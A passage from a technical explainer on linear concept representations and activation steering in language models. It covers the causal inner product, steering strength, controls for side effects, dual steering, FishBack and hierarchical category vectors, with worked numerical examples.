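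The concepts in G are perpendicular and have the same steering directions for every D, but the choice of D does affect the angles between concepts that overlap. A concept with the reading vector r_W + r_Z has a cosine of 0.71 with W under the M computed above. If we count the language direction four times as heavily, the cosine falls to 0.45, although gender and language are still perpendicular. An angle near 90 degrees is therefore easier to interpret than an intermediate one, whose size depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

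The assumption about the vocabulary can also fail. Without "reine", gender and language would be correlated among the remaining three words, because the only French word would be male. The cosine computed with C⁻¹ would be 0.5, and the supposed steering vector for gender, (1, −0.125), would raise the language score half as much as the gender score. Real vocabularies have such gaps. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector. One gap among 32,000 tokens hardly matters, but many gaps with the same pattern would.

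The method also works only for concepts that single words can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that truthfulness has no matched word pairs and that one pair may illustrate several concepts.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They used 22 concepts from a standard set of word analogies, including verb forms, plurals and capital cities, and added four pairs of languages and the contrast between common and uncommon synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs; male to female had 11.

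They first checked that the pairs for each concept shared a direction by projecting each pair's difference onto the mean difference of the other pairs. They used 100,000 random word pairs as the baseline. The matched pairs were clearly more aligned than the random ones for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was thing to part, as in "bus" and "seats", perhaps because a seat and a bus are not related in quite the same way as other parts and wholes.

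In a heatmap of the inner products between all the reading vectors, most values were close to zero. The larger values mostly made sense, with one block for the ten verb concepts and another for the four language concepts. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish. This may reflect spelling conventions rather than meaning, since French and Spanish capitalise words by similar rules while German capitalises all nouns.

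In LLaMA-2, ordinary cosines gave results mostly similar to those of the causal inner product, which surprised Park and colleagues. However, the contrast between common and uncommon words had high cosines with many unrelated concepts, and the causal inner product gave lower values for these pairs. English to French had low cosines with the other language pairs, but its causal inner product was high with French to German and French to Spanish, which also involve French, and near zero with German to Spanish, which does not. In Gemma-2B, a model from 2024, ordinary cosines did not reflect the concepts' meanings at all, but the causal inner product still did. This is better evidence than the LLaMA-2 results that the choice of inner product matters.

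Park and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2's initialisation or training may have left its unembedding vectors with similar variance in all directions, which would make C⁻¹ close to a multiple of the identity. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers another explanation. In its theoretical model of text, training tends to align each concept's reading vector with its steering vector. Since s_W is perpendicular to r_Z, the two reading vectors are then nearly perpendicular too.

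The zeros in the heatmap are weaker evidence than they appear, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues checked the vocabulary assumption by plotting s_W · u against s_Z · u for all tokens, and found no correlation between gender and English to French. This adds no further evidence, because when s = C⁻¹r, the covariance of these two values is exactly r_WᵀC⁻¹r_Z, the inner product already in the heatmap.

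Park and colleagues next tested contexts, using 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia. They took the dot product of each final activation with the French-to-Spanish reading vector, and the two languages separated clearly. By the log-odds formula, this dot product is proportional to the model's average log odds for the Spanish word over the French word across the 35 word pairs used to compute the vector. A competent model gives Spanish words higher odds in Spanish text, so this separation was expected. The gender vector did not separate the languages, which is more informative.

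Finally, they computed steering vectors as C⁻¹r and added them to the final activation in 15 contexts where "king" was the most likely next word. The gender vector changed only the odds of "queen" over "king", the capitalisation vector changed only the odds of "King" over "king", and the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither. These shifts follow directly from the unembedding vectors u. Adding cs changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by cs · (u(queen) − u(king)) in any context, so the 15 contexts amount to one test.

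Steering had mixed effects on the lists of most likely words, which depend on the whole vocabulary. After "Long live the", the top word changed smoothly from "king" to "queen". After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" reached the top at strength 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word was "her" at strength 0.2 and "woman" from 0.3 on, with "queen" second. The gender changed as intended, but "her" is an awkward continuation. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it determines only the odds between matched words.

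### Twenty-eight language contrasts in newer models

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used eight languages, which form 28 pairs: four Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). For comparison, they added three concepts unrelated to language.

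Most language pairs had a shared direction, though it was less clear than the one for male to female. It was weaker for similar languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Under the causal inner product, most contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that directions in a high-dimensional space can end up nearly perpendicular simply because of such a rescaling, so they give more weight to the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages.

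This less clearly supports the theory of causal separability. English to French and German to Spanish are not causally separable, because no word can be changed into both French and Spanish, so the theory doesn't predict a right angle between them. A simpler explanation is that the languages are about equally far apart. If the distances were exactly equal, two contrasts with no language in common would have a cosine of 0, and two that share a language would have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5. Of the 378 pairs of contrasts, 168 share a language. The contrasts also aren't 28 separate pieces of evidence, because the differences between eight points span at most seven dimensions.

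The exceptions might reflect meaning, grammar or spelling. Related languages share many letter sequences, and a token such as "est" is both a French word and a fragment of English ones. The evidence for the comparison is mainly heatmaps, and the exact size of each overlap depends on the free matrix D. Translations are only approximate counterfactual pairs, and all eight languages use the Latin alphabet.

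The contrasts distinguished the language of a context much as they had in LLaMA-2. Any contrast that included French or Spanish separated French passages from Spanish ones, while the German-to-English and male-to-female contrasts did not. The Italian-to-Portuguese contrast also separated them to some extent, although neither language appeared in the passages. A monitor for Portuguese built this way might also react to Spanish.

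Steering was less successful. Adding the vectors to the activations shifted the odds between translated words in the expected direction, but gave Marinov and colleagues only limited control over the generated text. The results were also very sensitive to context and to how the model splits words into tokens. A clear direction for a language at a model's last step therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers can reliably make the model write in that language.

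### Angles in the middle layers

None of these theorems apply to the middle layers, where most steering happens. At layer 15 of 30, for example, the scores are a complicated nonlinear function of the activation, so the log-odds formula does not hold. That layer also has no unembedding vectors from which to compute C. Park and colleagues leave extending their inner product to these layers for future work.

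Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one broad study of a 28-layer model, for instance, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15. The theory, however, explains linear structure only at the last layer, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Most of the known nonlinear representations also come from the last layer.

The problem with coordinates remains, since one can multiply a middle layer's activations by an invertible matrix and have the next layer undo the multiplication before using them. However, many transformers, including LLaMA-2, rescale each activation by its ordinary length before a layer uses it, so their computation uses ordinary length. This might make ordinary cosines less arbitrary in the middle layers, but it does not show that separable concepts are perpendicular there.

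One of several substitutes for the causal inner product is to reuse the unembedding covariance from the last layer. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether rescaling by this covariance helps to match a model's representations of one language with those of another, in 17 models and four language pairs. The covariance's directions did not measurably improve the match compared with random directions stretched by the same amounts. The test was of alignment between languages, not the angle between two concepts, but it gives no support for using this covariance outside the setting in which it was derived.

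A second substitute is the covariance of the layer's activations, Σ. The cosine between two steering vectors x and y then uses xᵀΣ⁻¹y in place of the ordinary dot product. When both groups of texts for y's concept have covariance Σ, this is the dot product of x, the other concept's mean difference, with Fisher's discriminant for y's concept. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses this rule to compare a reasoning direction with a safety direction at each layer. The cosine falls from 0.47 at the first layer to about zero at layers 9 and 10, and reaches −0.23 at layer 27. However, Σ is estimated from only 600 prompts, and an activation in a model of this depth typically has thousands of numbers. The measured variance is therefore zero in most directions, and the result depends on a small constant, 0.001, added to make Σ invertible. Repeating the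 calculation with a different constant would show whether the cosines stay the same.

Apart from that constant, this rule gives the same answer in all coordinates. The causal inner product does too, but the two can disagree, so coordinate independence can't determine which angle is right. If the activations in the example had identity covariance, the steering vectors for gender and language would have a cosine of −0.6 under Σ⁻¹ and 0 under the causal inner product.

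*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measures vectors by their effect on the output instead. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the activation at a middle layer. Let H be the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The inner product of two small changes x and y is xᵀJᵀHJy, so they are perpendicular if their effects on the next-token probabilities are uncorrelated. This is the closest counterpart to the causal rule for steering vectors, xᵀCy, which gives all tokens equal weight. However, J and H vary with context, so the angle between gender and language does too. This inner product also ignores any change that doesn't affect the next token's probabilities, even if it affects those of later tokens.

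In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also build an inner product from the representations themselves, but they use it to divide activations into units that remain distinguishable when several are active at once. If up to K units are active together, the inner product between any two must be smaller than 1/(2K − 1), or about 0.01 for K = 50. All units must therefore be nearly perpendicular, whether or not their concepts can vary freely, so a right angle under this inner product isn't evidence of causal separability.

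You can measure how a gender steering vector affects a probe for language without choosing an inner product. You train the probe at the layer where you intend to steer, then take its dot product with the gender vector. If the result is close to zero compared with the probe's dot product with the language steering vector, adding the gender vector barely changes the probe's score for language, whatever coordinates you use. Later layers may still extract language differently from the probe, so you also have to check the model's output.

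## Adding the vector and checking what else changes

To steer, a program replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. The researcher has to choose the units of α and the tokens that receive the vector, and then find out what else the addition changed.

### Strength, scaling and position

Strengths in different papers are often not comparable. Suppose the activations at some layer have length 50 and the mean difference has length 10. If v is the raw mean difference, a strength of 1 adds 10 units, the full distance between the two averages. If the researcher has scaled v to length 1, the same strength adds 1 unit. A strength can also be a fraction of the activation's length, so that 0.33 adds 16.5 units. *Genesis Steering* (2026) gives its strengths both for a unit vector and in multiples of the raw mean difference, which lets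 readers convert between the two.

Using the raw steering vector preserves the distance between the two concept values. Scaling it to unit length gives every concept an equally long push, and scaling it to a fraction of the activation's length also adjusts for layers and tokens with longer activations. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) uses a fraction of 0.33, chosen after trials in which the output changed but stayed coherent. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) uses 0.35 and then scales the result back to the activation's original length, so that only the direction changes. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation, this turns the activation by about 19 degrees.

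Researchers can add the vector to every token of the prompt, to the last token only, or to every token including those the model generates. Adding it to generated tokens keeps steering the model throughout a long answer, but gives errors more chances to accumulate. Kozlowski and Boutyline added it only to the word they were asking about. For example, they steered "piano" towards "beautiful" and then asked whether the model associated pianos more with "soft" or "hard". They did not add the vector to the token from which the model predicts its answer, so the vector could affect the answer only by changing how the model represented the piano.

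### What happens as the strength grows

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effect of α in an idealized model that has learned its training data perfectly and has only one step after the activation. Let M(z) be the average log probability of token z in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. In this model, steering with the mean difference gives

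P(z after steering) ∝ P(z before steering) × exp(αM(z)).

Suppose a model is about to complete "Today I feel" with one of three words, and v is a vector for joy. Let M be 0 for "fine", 2 for "happy" and 3 for "ecstatic".

| Word | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| happy | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| ecstatic | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
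| happy or ecstatic | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

As α increases, a word gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all words, weighted by their steered probabilities. That average keeps rising with α, so "happy" peaks and then declines, and only the word with the highest M rises throughout. The total probability of joyful words follows an S-shaped curve. At α = 2 the output is mostly joyful and still varied, while at α = 4 the model produces "ecstatic" almost every time.

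The theory also covers cross-entropy, the average of −log P for the token that actually comes next in a text. For small α, cross-entropy rises by ½α² times the average variance of M, so doubling α roughly doubles the change in the concept but quadruples the rise in cross-entropy. Taimeskhanov and his co-authors conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. This is close to an assumption in the idealized model, since any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse. But they also found the U-shaped curve in real models, using a million tokens of web text. Cross-entropy on web text is still a crude measure of damage, because a model steered to write joyfully would predict ordinary web pages less well even if its own writing were flawless.

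Real transformers also rescale activations, which limits what a large α can do. As α grows, v dominates the activation, and the scores approach the dot products of the rescaled v with the unembedding vectors, regardless of the prompt. At a strength of 200, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found "horrifying", "destruction" and "terror" among the ten most likely tokens for a vector meant to represent evil. The list for lying included "absurd" and "thieves", but also "truth" and "spiritual", so that vector may be impure.

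Multiplying v by the unembedding vectors gives each word a weight, and it takes little enough compute to do before steering. Billa found that the target word's weight predicts how much steering raises that word's probability, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

Experiments have given different results on whether the concept keeps growing stronger in the output as steering strength increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested 12 concepts, using a language model to judge whether each answer contained the concept, and found mostly S-shaped curves. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) instead found that personality traits became more visible and then less so as the strength went from 1 to 20, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. A minority of traits, mainly those involving formatting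 and style, benefited from stronger steering.

Part of the disagreement may come from how judges score incoherent text. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength of the mean-difference vector from 0.2 to 0.4 on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82. A combined score for fluency and following instructions fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At strength 4 the combined score was 0.04, but the concept score was still rising because the judge detected words related to the concept in incoherent text. A judge scoring for a recognisable personality would presumably have given the same text a lower score.

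Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the strength in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and doesn't collapse onto a few tokens. The second is to choose, from the strengths below that, the one that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. The best strength differs between prompts, so a single setting will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

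### Baselines and controls

A steered answer is hard to interpret without an unsteered one to compare it with. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added a unit-length mean difference at layer 40, at every token position, and always took the most likely next token, so that chance could not cause differences between runs. It also ran the same program with α = 0 to provide an unsteered baseline. Comparing this baseline with the original answers reveals any difference between the copy of the model used for steering and the one that produced those answers.

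Any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, so a comparison with the unsteered baseline isn't enough to tell whether the vector's direction matters. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are joyful without steering, 22% with random vectors and 65% with the joy vector. Then 43 of the 45 percentage points gained with the joy vector depend on its direction. If the random vectors damage fluency as much as the joy vector does, the damage comes from the vector's length, but if they leave fluency intact, it comes from something about the joy direction.

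*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applies this control and two stricter ones to contrastive activation addition. The second control computes a vector from the same examples after shuffling their labels. The third matches the amount of disruption on unrelated prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)].

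This is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. Across 109 combinations of settings, the real vectors had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction on new questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.105 to 0.144. All three controls had average effects near zero. Each comparison used only 20 control directions, so the paper treats the comparison for any single setting as descriptive.

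Matching disruption matters because a random vector of the same length can be too weak a baseline. If only a tenth of the directions at a layer affected the output, a random vector would have about a tenth of its squared length in those directions. A vector computed from real activations would probably have a much larger share there, so it would change the output more than a random vector of equal length, whether or not it captured the concept.

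A full test therefore needs at least three measurements, all at a strength chosen on other prompts:

1. For the target, measure the probability of the desired words or the share of answers that show the behaviour.
2. For off-target effects, measure the KL divergence on unrelated prompts and the scores on tasks that steering should leave alone. If a particular concept matters, such as language when steering gender, measure it directly.
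3. For fluency, rate whether the answers are coherent and still address the request.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines measurements of language quality, task capabilities, safety and reliability into one score for side effects. In both models tested, the intended effects and the side effects generally increased with steering strength, and no activation method produced a larger intended effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. Some of these methods beat prompting on existing benchmarks, so counting side effects changed the ranking. The result depends on how the score weights its parts, so someone who cares only about fluency might rank the methods differently.

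### Whether the cosine predicts side effects

In their two studies, Kozlowski and Boutyline looked for a pattern in the off-target effects. The 2025 study, written with Dai, covered 28 semantic scales such as kind to cruel and beautiful to ugly. For each scale, the researchers took ten pairs of opposites, normalized the difference between each pair's vectors to length 1 and averaged the results. The vectors came from the embedding matrix, where the model looks up its first vector for each token. The researchers then moved a word such as "winter" along one scale and asked the model to choose between the opposites of another.

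The off-target effects were roughly proportional to the cosine between the two scales' vectors. For instance, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. It was smaller but still clear in the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Many pairs of scales had cosines below 0.05, and many others between 0.1 and 0.3.

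In 2026, Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the test with 360 words and 32 scales in the middle layers of two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters. The cosine again predicted both the direction and the size of the side effects. The side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also weaker, by a factor of about ten. The larger model was harder to steer in general, so its weaker side effects aren't evidence that it keeps the concepts further apart.

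This pattern doesn't have to hold mathematically. If the model's value for kindness were the dot product with the kindness vector, adding the beauty vector would change kindness in proportion to the cosine. But the value can depend on a different direction, as in the earlier two-number example, where the steering vectors for gender and language had a cosine of −0.6 and no effect on each other's concept. The two studies are evidence that ordinary cosines give a useful warning of side effects for scales of this kind, but they don't show that a low cosine rules out side effects for other concepts.

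Whether these side effects are errors is also debatable, since people who find something beautiful tend to rate it as kind too. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the cosines between scales correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the same scales go together in a survey of 1,750 Americans. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied the rescaling behind the causal inner product, the word positions matched the survey about 20% less well. Removing the overlap may reduce side effects, but it also removes associations that people share. A researcher needs the concepts separated to get a beautiful but cruel character, but may prefer to keep the overlap for a natural description.

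### Dual steering

Adding a probe to an activation causes side effects for a more basic reason, and *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a remedy for the model's last step. Each final activation h gives every token a probability, and these probabilities determine an average unembedding vector:

φ(h) = Σ P(y given h) u(y).

We take the dot product of a probe β with h, as we do with an unembedding vector, so β belongs in the same space as the unembedding vectors and their average φ. Adding β to h therefore mixes two kinds of object. Dual steering instead adds β to φ, then finds the activation that produces the new average.

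For example, suppose a model can complete "He is my" with one of three words, whose unembedding vectors are father (0, 0), mother (1, 0) and friend (1, 1). Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so h = (−1.79, 1.10). The first number is the log odds of "mother" against "father", and the second is the log odds of "friend" against "mother". The gender probe is (1, 0), and we want to make "mother" six times as likely as "father".

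Ordinary addition raises the first entry of h from −1.79 to 1.79, which multiplies the odds of "mother" against "father" by 36. But "friend" also has a 1 in its first entry, so its odds against "father" rise by the same factor. The three words now have weights of 1, 6 and 18.

Dual steering starts from the average unembedding vector, which is 0.6 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 1) = (0.4, 0.3). Adding multiples of (1, 0) leaves the second entry at 0.3. Only "friend" has a nonzero second entry, so its probability stays at 0.3. When the average reaches (0.9, 0.3), the word at (1, 0) has probability 0.6 and the word at (0, 0) has probability 0.1.

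| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary addition | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Dual steering | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Both methods reach odds of 6 to 1, but ordinary addition makes "friend" the most likely word, even though that word has no gender. Dual steering moves h to (1.79, −0.69), so it also lowers the second number, by exactly enough to cancel the boost to "friend".

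### What the theorem requires

The guarantee assumes that the probe, used in the logistic-regression formula given earlier, gives the concept's correct probability at every activation. It also assumes that, among all activations with a given value of β · h, there is one whose output has the smallest KL divergence from the original output. At that activation, φ equals the original φ plus a multiple of β, so dual steering reaches the desired probe reading with the least change to the output as a whole.

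The second part concerns off-target concepts and needs a further condition. All male–female pairs must split in the same ratio, so that "mother" has the same odds against "father" as "aunt" has against "uncle". This must hold at the original activation and at every activation with the desired probe reading. We can then merge each pair into one item, such as "parent", and call the probabilities of the merged items and the unpaired words the off-target distribution. The total divergence becomes

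D(before ‖ after) = m × D(gender before ‖ gender after) + D(off-target before ‖ off-target after),

where m is the total probability of the paired words before steering. The probe reading fixes the gender probabilities, so the first term is constant. Minimizing the total therefore minimizes the off-target term. In the example, the off-target divergence is 0.38 for ordinary addition and 0 for dual steering.

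The method finds the new activation in a series of small steps. Each step solves Cx = β for x and moves h a short way along x, where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. If all tokens had equal weight, the first step would follow the steering vector given by the causal inner product. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, C is almost zero in most directions, so the method adds a small constant to keep the equation solvable.

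### Results on Gemma-3-4B

The main language experiments used Gemma-3-4B, an open model from 2025. They covered three changes of verb form and the change from English to French, with more than 300 word pairs in total. The researchers took final activations from 10,000 web texts and kept those where the three most likely next words were all on one side of the contrast and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

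Both methods brought the target concept's probability close to 1. Dual steering did better on all three measures of side effects: the total probability of the paired words, the off-target divergence and the change in the ranking of off-target items. In one example, the context was "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and "maintain" and "operate" were likely next words. When the model was steered towards the third person, ordinary addition shifted much of the probability to the word "to" along the way, while dual steering shifted it directly to "maintains" and "operates".

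Dual steering makes the intended change while preserving the off-target distribution, even where the context rules that change out, as in the ungrammatical "To build and maintains". The experiments measured next-word probabilities, so they don't show that a longer text would be more fluent. The selected contexts also favour cases where the concept is about to appear, whereas most next words in a paragraph have no counterpart in the other value.

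The theorem's first condition also failed in practice. When the probe reading was the same, activations on the dual path usually gave the target concept a lower probability than real contexts did. Dual steering still had smaller side effects than ordinary addition, so it may be useful even where its guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

### Mean differences are not probes

A mean difference, unlike a probe, is the right kind of object to add to an activation, but adding it can still have side effects. Suppose we compute the vector from the example's two contexts, one with the original probabilities and one with the ideal steered probabilities. The difference is (1.79, −0.69) − (−1.79, 1.10) = (3.58, −1.79).

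| Strength | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At strength 1, the result is exactly right. At strength 0.5, some probability goes to "friend", because moving in a straight line between two activations favours words that are likely at both activations. At strength 2, "friend" has almost no probability.

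*The Information Geometry of Softmax* argues in general terms that adding a mean difference minimizes a KL divergence with its two arguments reversed. The total probability of the paired words is then a weight that depends on where the steering ends, so the method can reduce the divergence by moving probability away from those words. The paper therefore proves no off-target guarantee for mean differences.

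In the experiments, however, adding mean differences often kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant, and so kept the off-target divergence low. The ranking of off-target items could still change considerably. The same mean differences also separated the two groups of contexts well when used as probes, and dual steering along them preserved off-target concepts better than addition did. Dual steering can therefore still help someone who has a clean mean difference, but they have less to gain from it than someone who has only a probe.

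### Carrying the idea to inner layers

Dual steering works only on the final activation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the idea to inner layers. They measure the cost of a small change δ to an inner activation by how much it alters the next-token probabilities:

cost = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

This G is the matrix behind the output-based inner product for middle layers described earlier, with J for the derivatives through the later layers and H for the weighted covariance of the unembedding vectors. It comes from the model itself, whereas other methods fit curves to collected activations. Multiplying a final-layer probe β by Jᵀ gives q, which shows how fast the concept's score changes with each number in the inner activation. To raise the score by ρ at the lowest cost, the best change is

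δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q),

with a small correction where G has no inverse.

Suppose G = diag(100, 1) and q = (1, 1), so that both numbers affect the concept equally but changing the first disturbs the output much more. To raise the score by 1, a step along q is (0.5, 0.5) and disturbs the output by 12.6. The best step is about (0.01, 0.99) and disturbs it by 0.5. If q were (1, 0), both rules would give the same step. The method therefore helps when some directions disturb the output much more than others and the concept depends on both kinds of direction.

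Wang and colleagues found that G was extremely uneven. In GPT-2 Small, its effective number of dimensions was between 2% and 17% of the number of entries in the activation, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, it was below 0.2%.

The experiment covered three verb forms: third person, "-ing" and past tense. Every method had to reach the same probability for the target form, and the methods were then compared by their KL divergence among words unrelated to the concept. The table gives the other method's median divergence relative to FishBack's, followed by the share of cases in which FishBack's divergence was lower.

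| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Activation addition | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best of five other methods in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

Replacing G with the identity isolates the geometry's contribution, which is moderate. Contrastive activation addition still had the smaller side effects in about three cases out of ten. The figures for the larger models cover only early and middle layers. At a layer about three-quarters of the way through each of these models, using G no longer had a significant advantage over using the identity. G was also less uneven there, which is consistent with the theory.

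Wang and colleagues' measure of side effects misses any probability that moves from the paired words to the unrelated words as a group, because they rescale the probabilities of the unrelated words to sum to 1 before comparing them. In the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", ordinary addition would get a perfect score, because "friend" is the only unrelated word and its rescaled probability is always 1. Also measuring the total probability of the paired words, as the dual steering experiments did, would detect this shift.

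Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough, because under their approximation for small changes, steering with G can never have larger side effects than steering without it. How much G reduces side effects for sentiment or sycophancy is an open question. On the larger models, FishBack also needs a few hundred partial runs of the network for each context, whereas adding a mean difference needs none. Since G depends on the context, steering a whole paragraph would mean recomputing or approximating G as the text grows.

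## Concepts with many values, and categories within categories

A model that can write in ten languages has a difference vector for each pair of languages, rather than a single vector for language. As with the language contrasts above, these differences are not independent. With k values, k − 1 differences determine all the others, so it is simpler to keep one vector per value.

### One vector for each value

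Let μᵢ be the average activation at value i and r a reference point shared by all the values. The vector for value i is

vᵢ = μᵢ − r.

The difference between two of these vectors is always μᵢ − μⱼ, but the vectors' lengths and the angles between them depend on the reference point. Suppose three values have the averages (10, 2, 0), (10, −1, 1.73) and (10, −1, −1.73). If the reference point is zero, any two of the vectors have a cosine of 0.94, because they share a large first coordinate. If it is the mean of the three averages, (10, 0, 0), the cosine is −0.5.

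Common references are the averages over all the values, over neutral texts and over the whole vocabulary. If the reference is the average over the values, the vectors sum to zero. If the k values are also equally far apart, the cosine between any two vectors is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two values, −0.5 for three and about −0.05 for twenty. A slightly negative cosine between two of many values therefore doesn't show that the model treats them as opposites.

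The right steering vector depends on whether the text's current value is known. If the text is in French, it is better to add German minus French, because adding only v for German gives μ(French) + μ(German) − r, which still contains what is specific to French.

### A category as a vector with a length

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory of the model's last step to such concepts. They wanted vectors for properties such as being an animal. These properties have no counterfactual pairs, because no word is the non-animal version of "dog".

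They first change coordinates so that the ordinary dot product equals the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. The new vector for a word y is

g(y) = C^(−1/2) (u(y) − ū),

where ū is the average unembedding vector and C the covariance of the unembedding vectors. This step is called whitening, and after it the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. The same vector can then both read a concept and steer it.

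An ideal vector ℓ for "animal" should make animal words more likely without affecting which animal the model picks. Adding ℓ to the final activation changes the log odds of word y₁ against word y₀ by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). The odds of "cat" against "dog" must stay the same, so g("cat") and g("dog") have the same dot product with ℓ. The odds of "cat" against "table" must rise, so g("cat") has a larger dot product with ℓ than g("table") does. In this idealization, all animal words therefore share one dot product with ℓ, and all other words share a lower one, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero.

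This also gives ℓ a natural length. If we scale it so that ℓ · g(y) = |ℓ|² for animal words, then ℓ · g(y)/|ℓ|² is 1 for animal words and 0 for all others. The length matters because subtracting two directions of arbitrary length gives an arbitrary result. Once the lengths are fixed, the bird vector minus the mammal vector is the steering vector from mammal to bird.

Sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish should form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Suppose instead that fish, bird and mammal were at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Any steering that multiplied the odds of mammal against fish by e² would also multiply the odds of bird against fish by e, so the model could not make mammals more likely without changing the odds between birds and fish. If the model can set the three probabilities freely, the vectors can't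 lie on one line.

### Right angles between levels

The difference mammal minus animal separates mammals from other animals and has a dot product of zero with the vectors for words that don't refer to animals. It represents a choice among animals, which the animal vector must not affect. Park and colleagues conclude that the animal vector is at right angles to both mammal minus animal and bird minus mammal.

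In a three-dimensional example, mammal words are at (3, 0, 0), bird words at (0, 3, 0), fish words at (0, 0, 3) and all other words at (0, 0, 0). The mammal vector is (3, 0, 0), because its dot product with mammal words is 9, its squared length, and its dot product with all other words is 0. The animal vector is (1, 1, 1), whose dot product with every animal word is 3, again its squared length. The mammal vector minus the animal vector is (2, −1, −1), which is perpendicular to the animal vector because their dot product is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The points for the three categories form a triangle, and the animal vector runs from the origin to the triangle's centre, perpendicular to its plane.

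The right angle depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the mammal, bird and fish words were instead at (2, 2, 0), (2, −1, 1.73) and (2, −1, −1.73). The animal vector would be (2, 0, 0) and the mammal vector (1.2, 2.4, 0). Both meet the requirements on dot products, but the cosine between animal and (mammal − animal) is −0.32 rather than 0. Whitening fixes this by making the vocabulary vary equally in all directions. If the three groups are equally large and most of the vocabulary lies at the origin, this is possible only if the groups are almost perpendicular. The same argument applies to groups that aren't kinds of animal.

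### The WordNet experiments

WordNet is a database that arranges English words under increasingly general headings. Park and colleagues took all headings with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which gave 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. A category contains all the words below it, so "dog" belongs to both mammal and animal. Park and colleagues added the words' plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms.

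They estimated a category's vector from the mean m and covariance Σ of its whitened word vectors. The estimated vector points in the direction of Σ⁻¹m, and its length is the projection of m onto that direction. Like Fisher's discriminant, this method favours directions along which the word vectors vary little.

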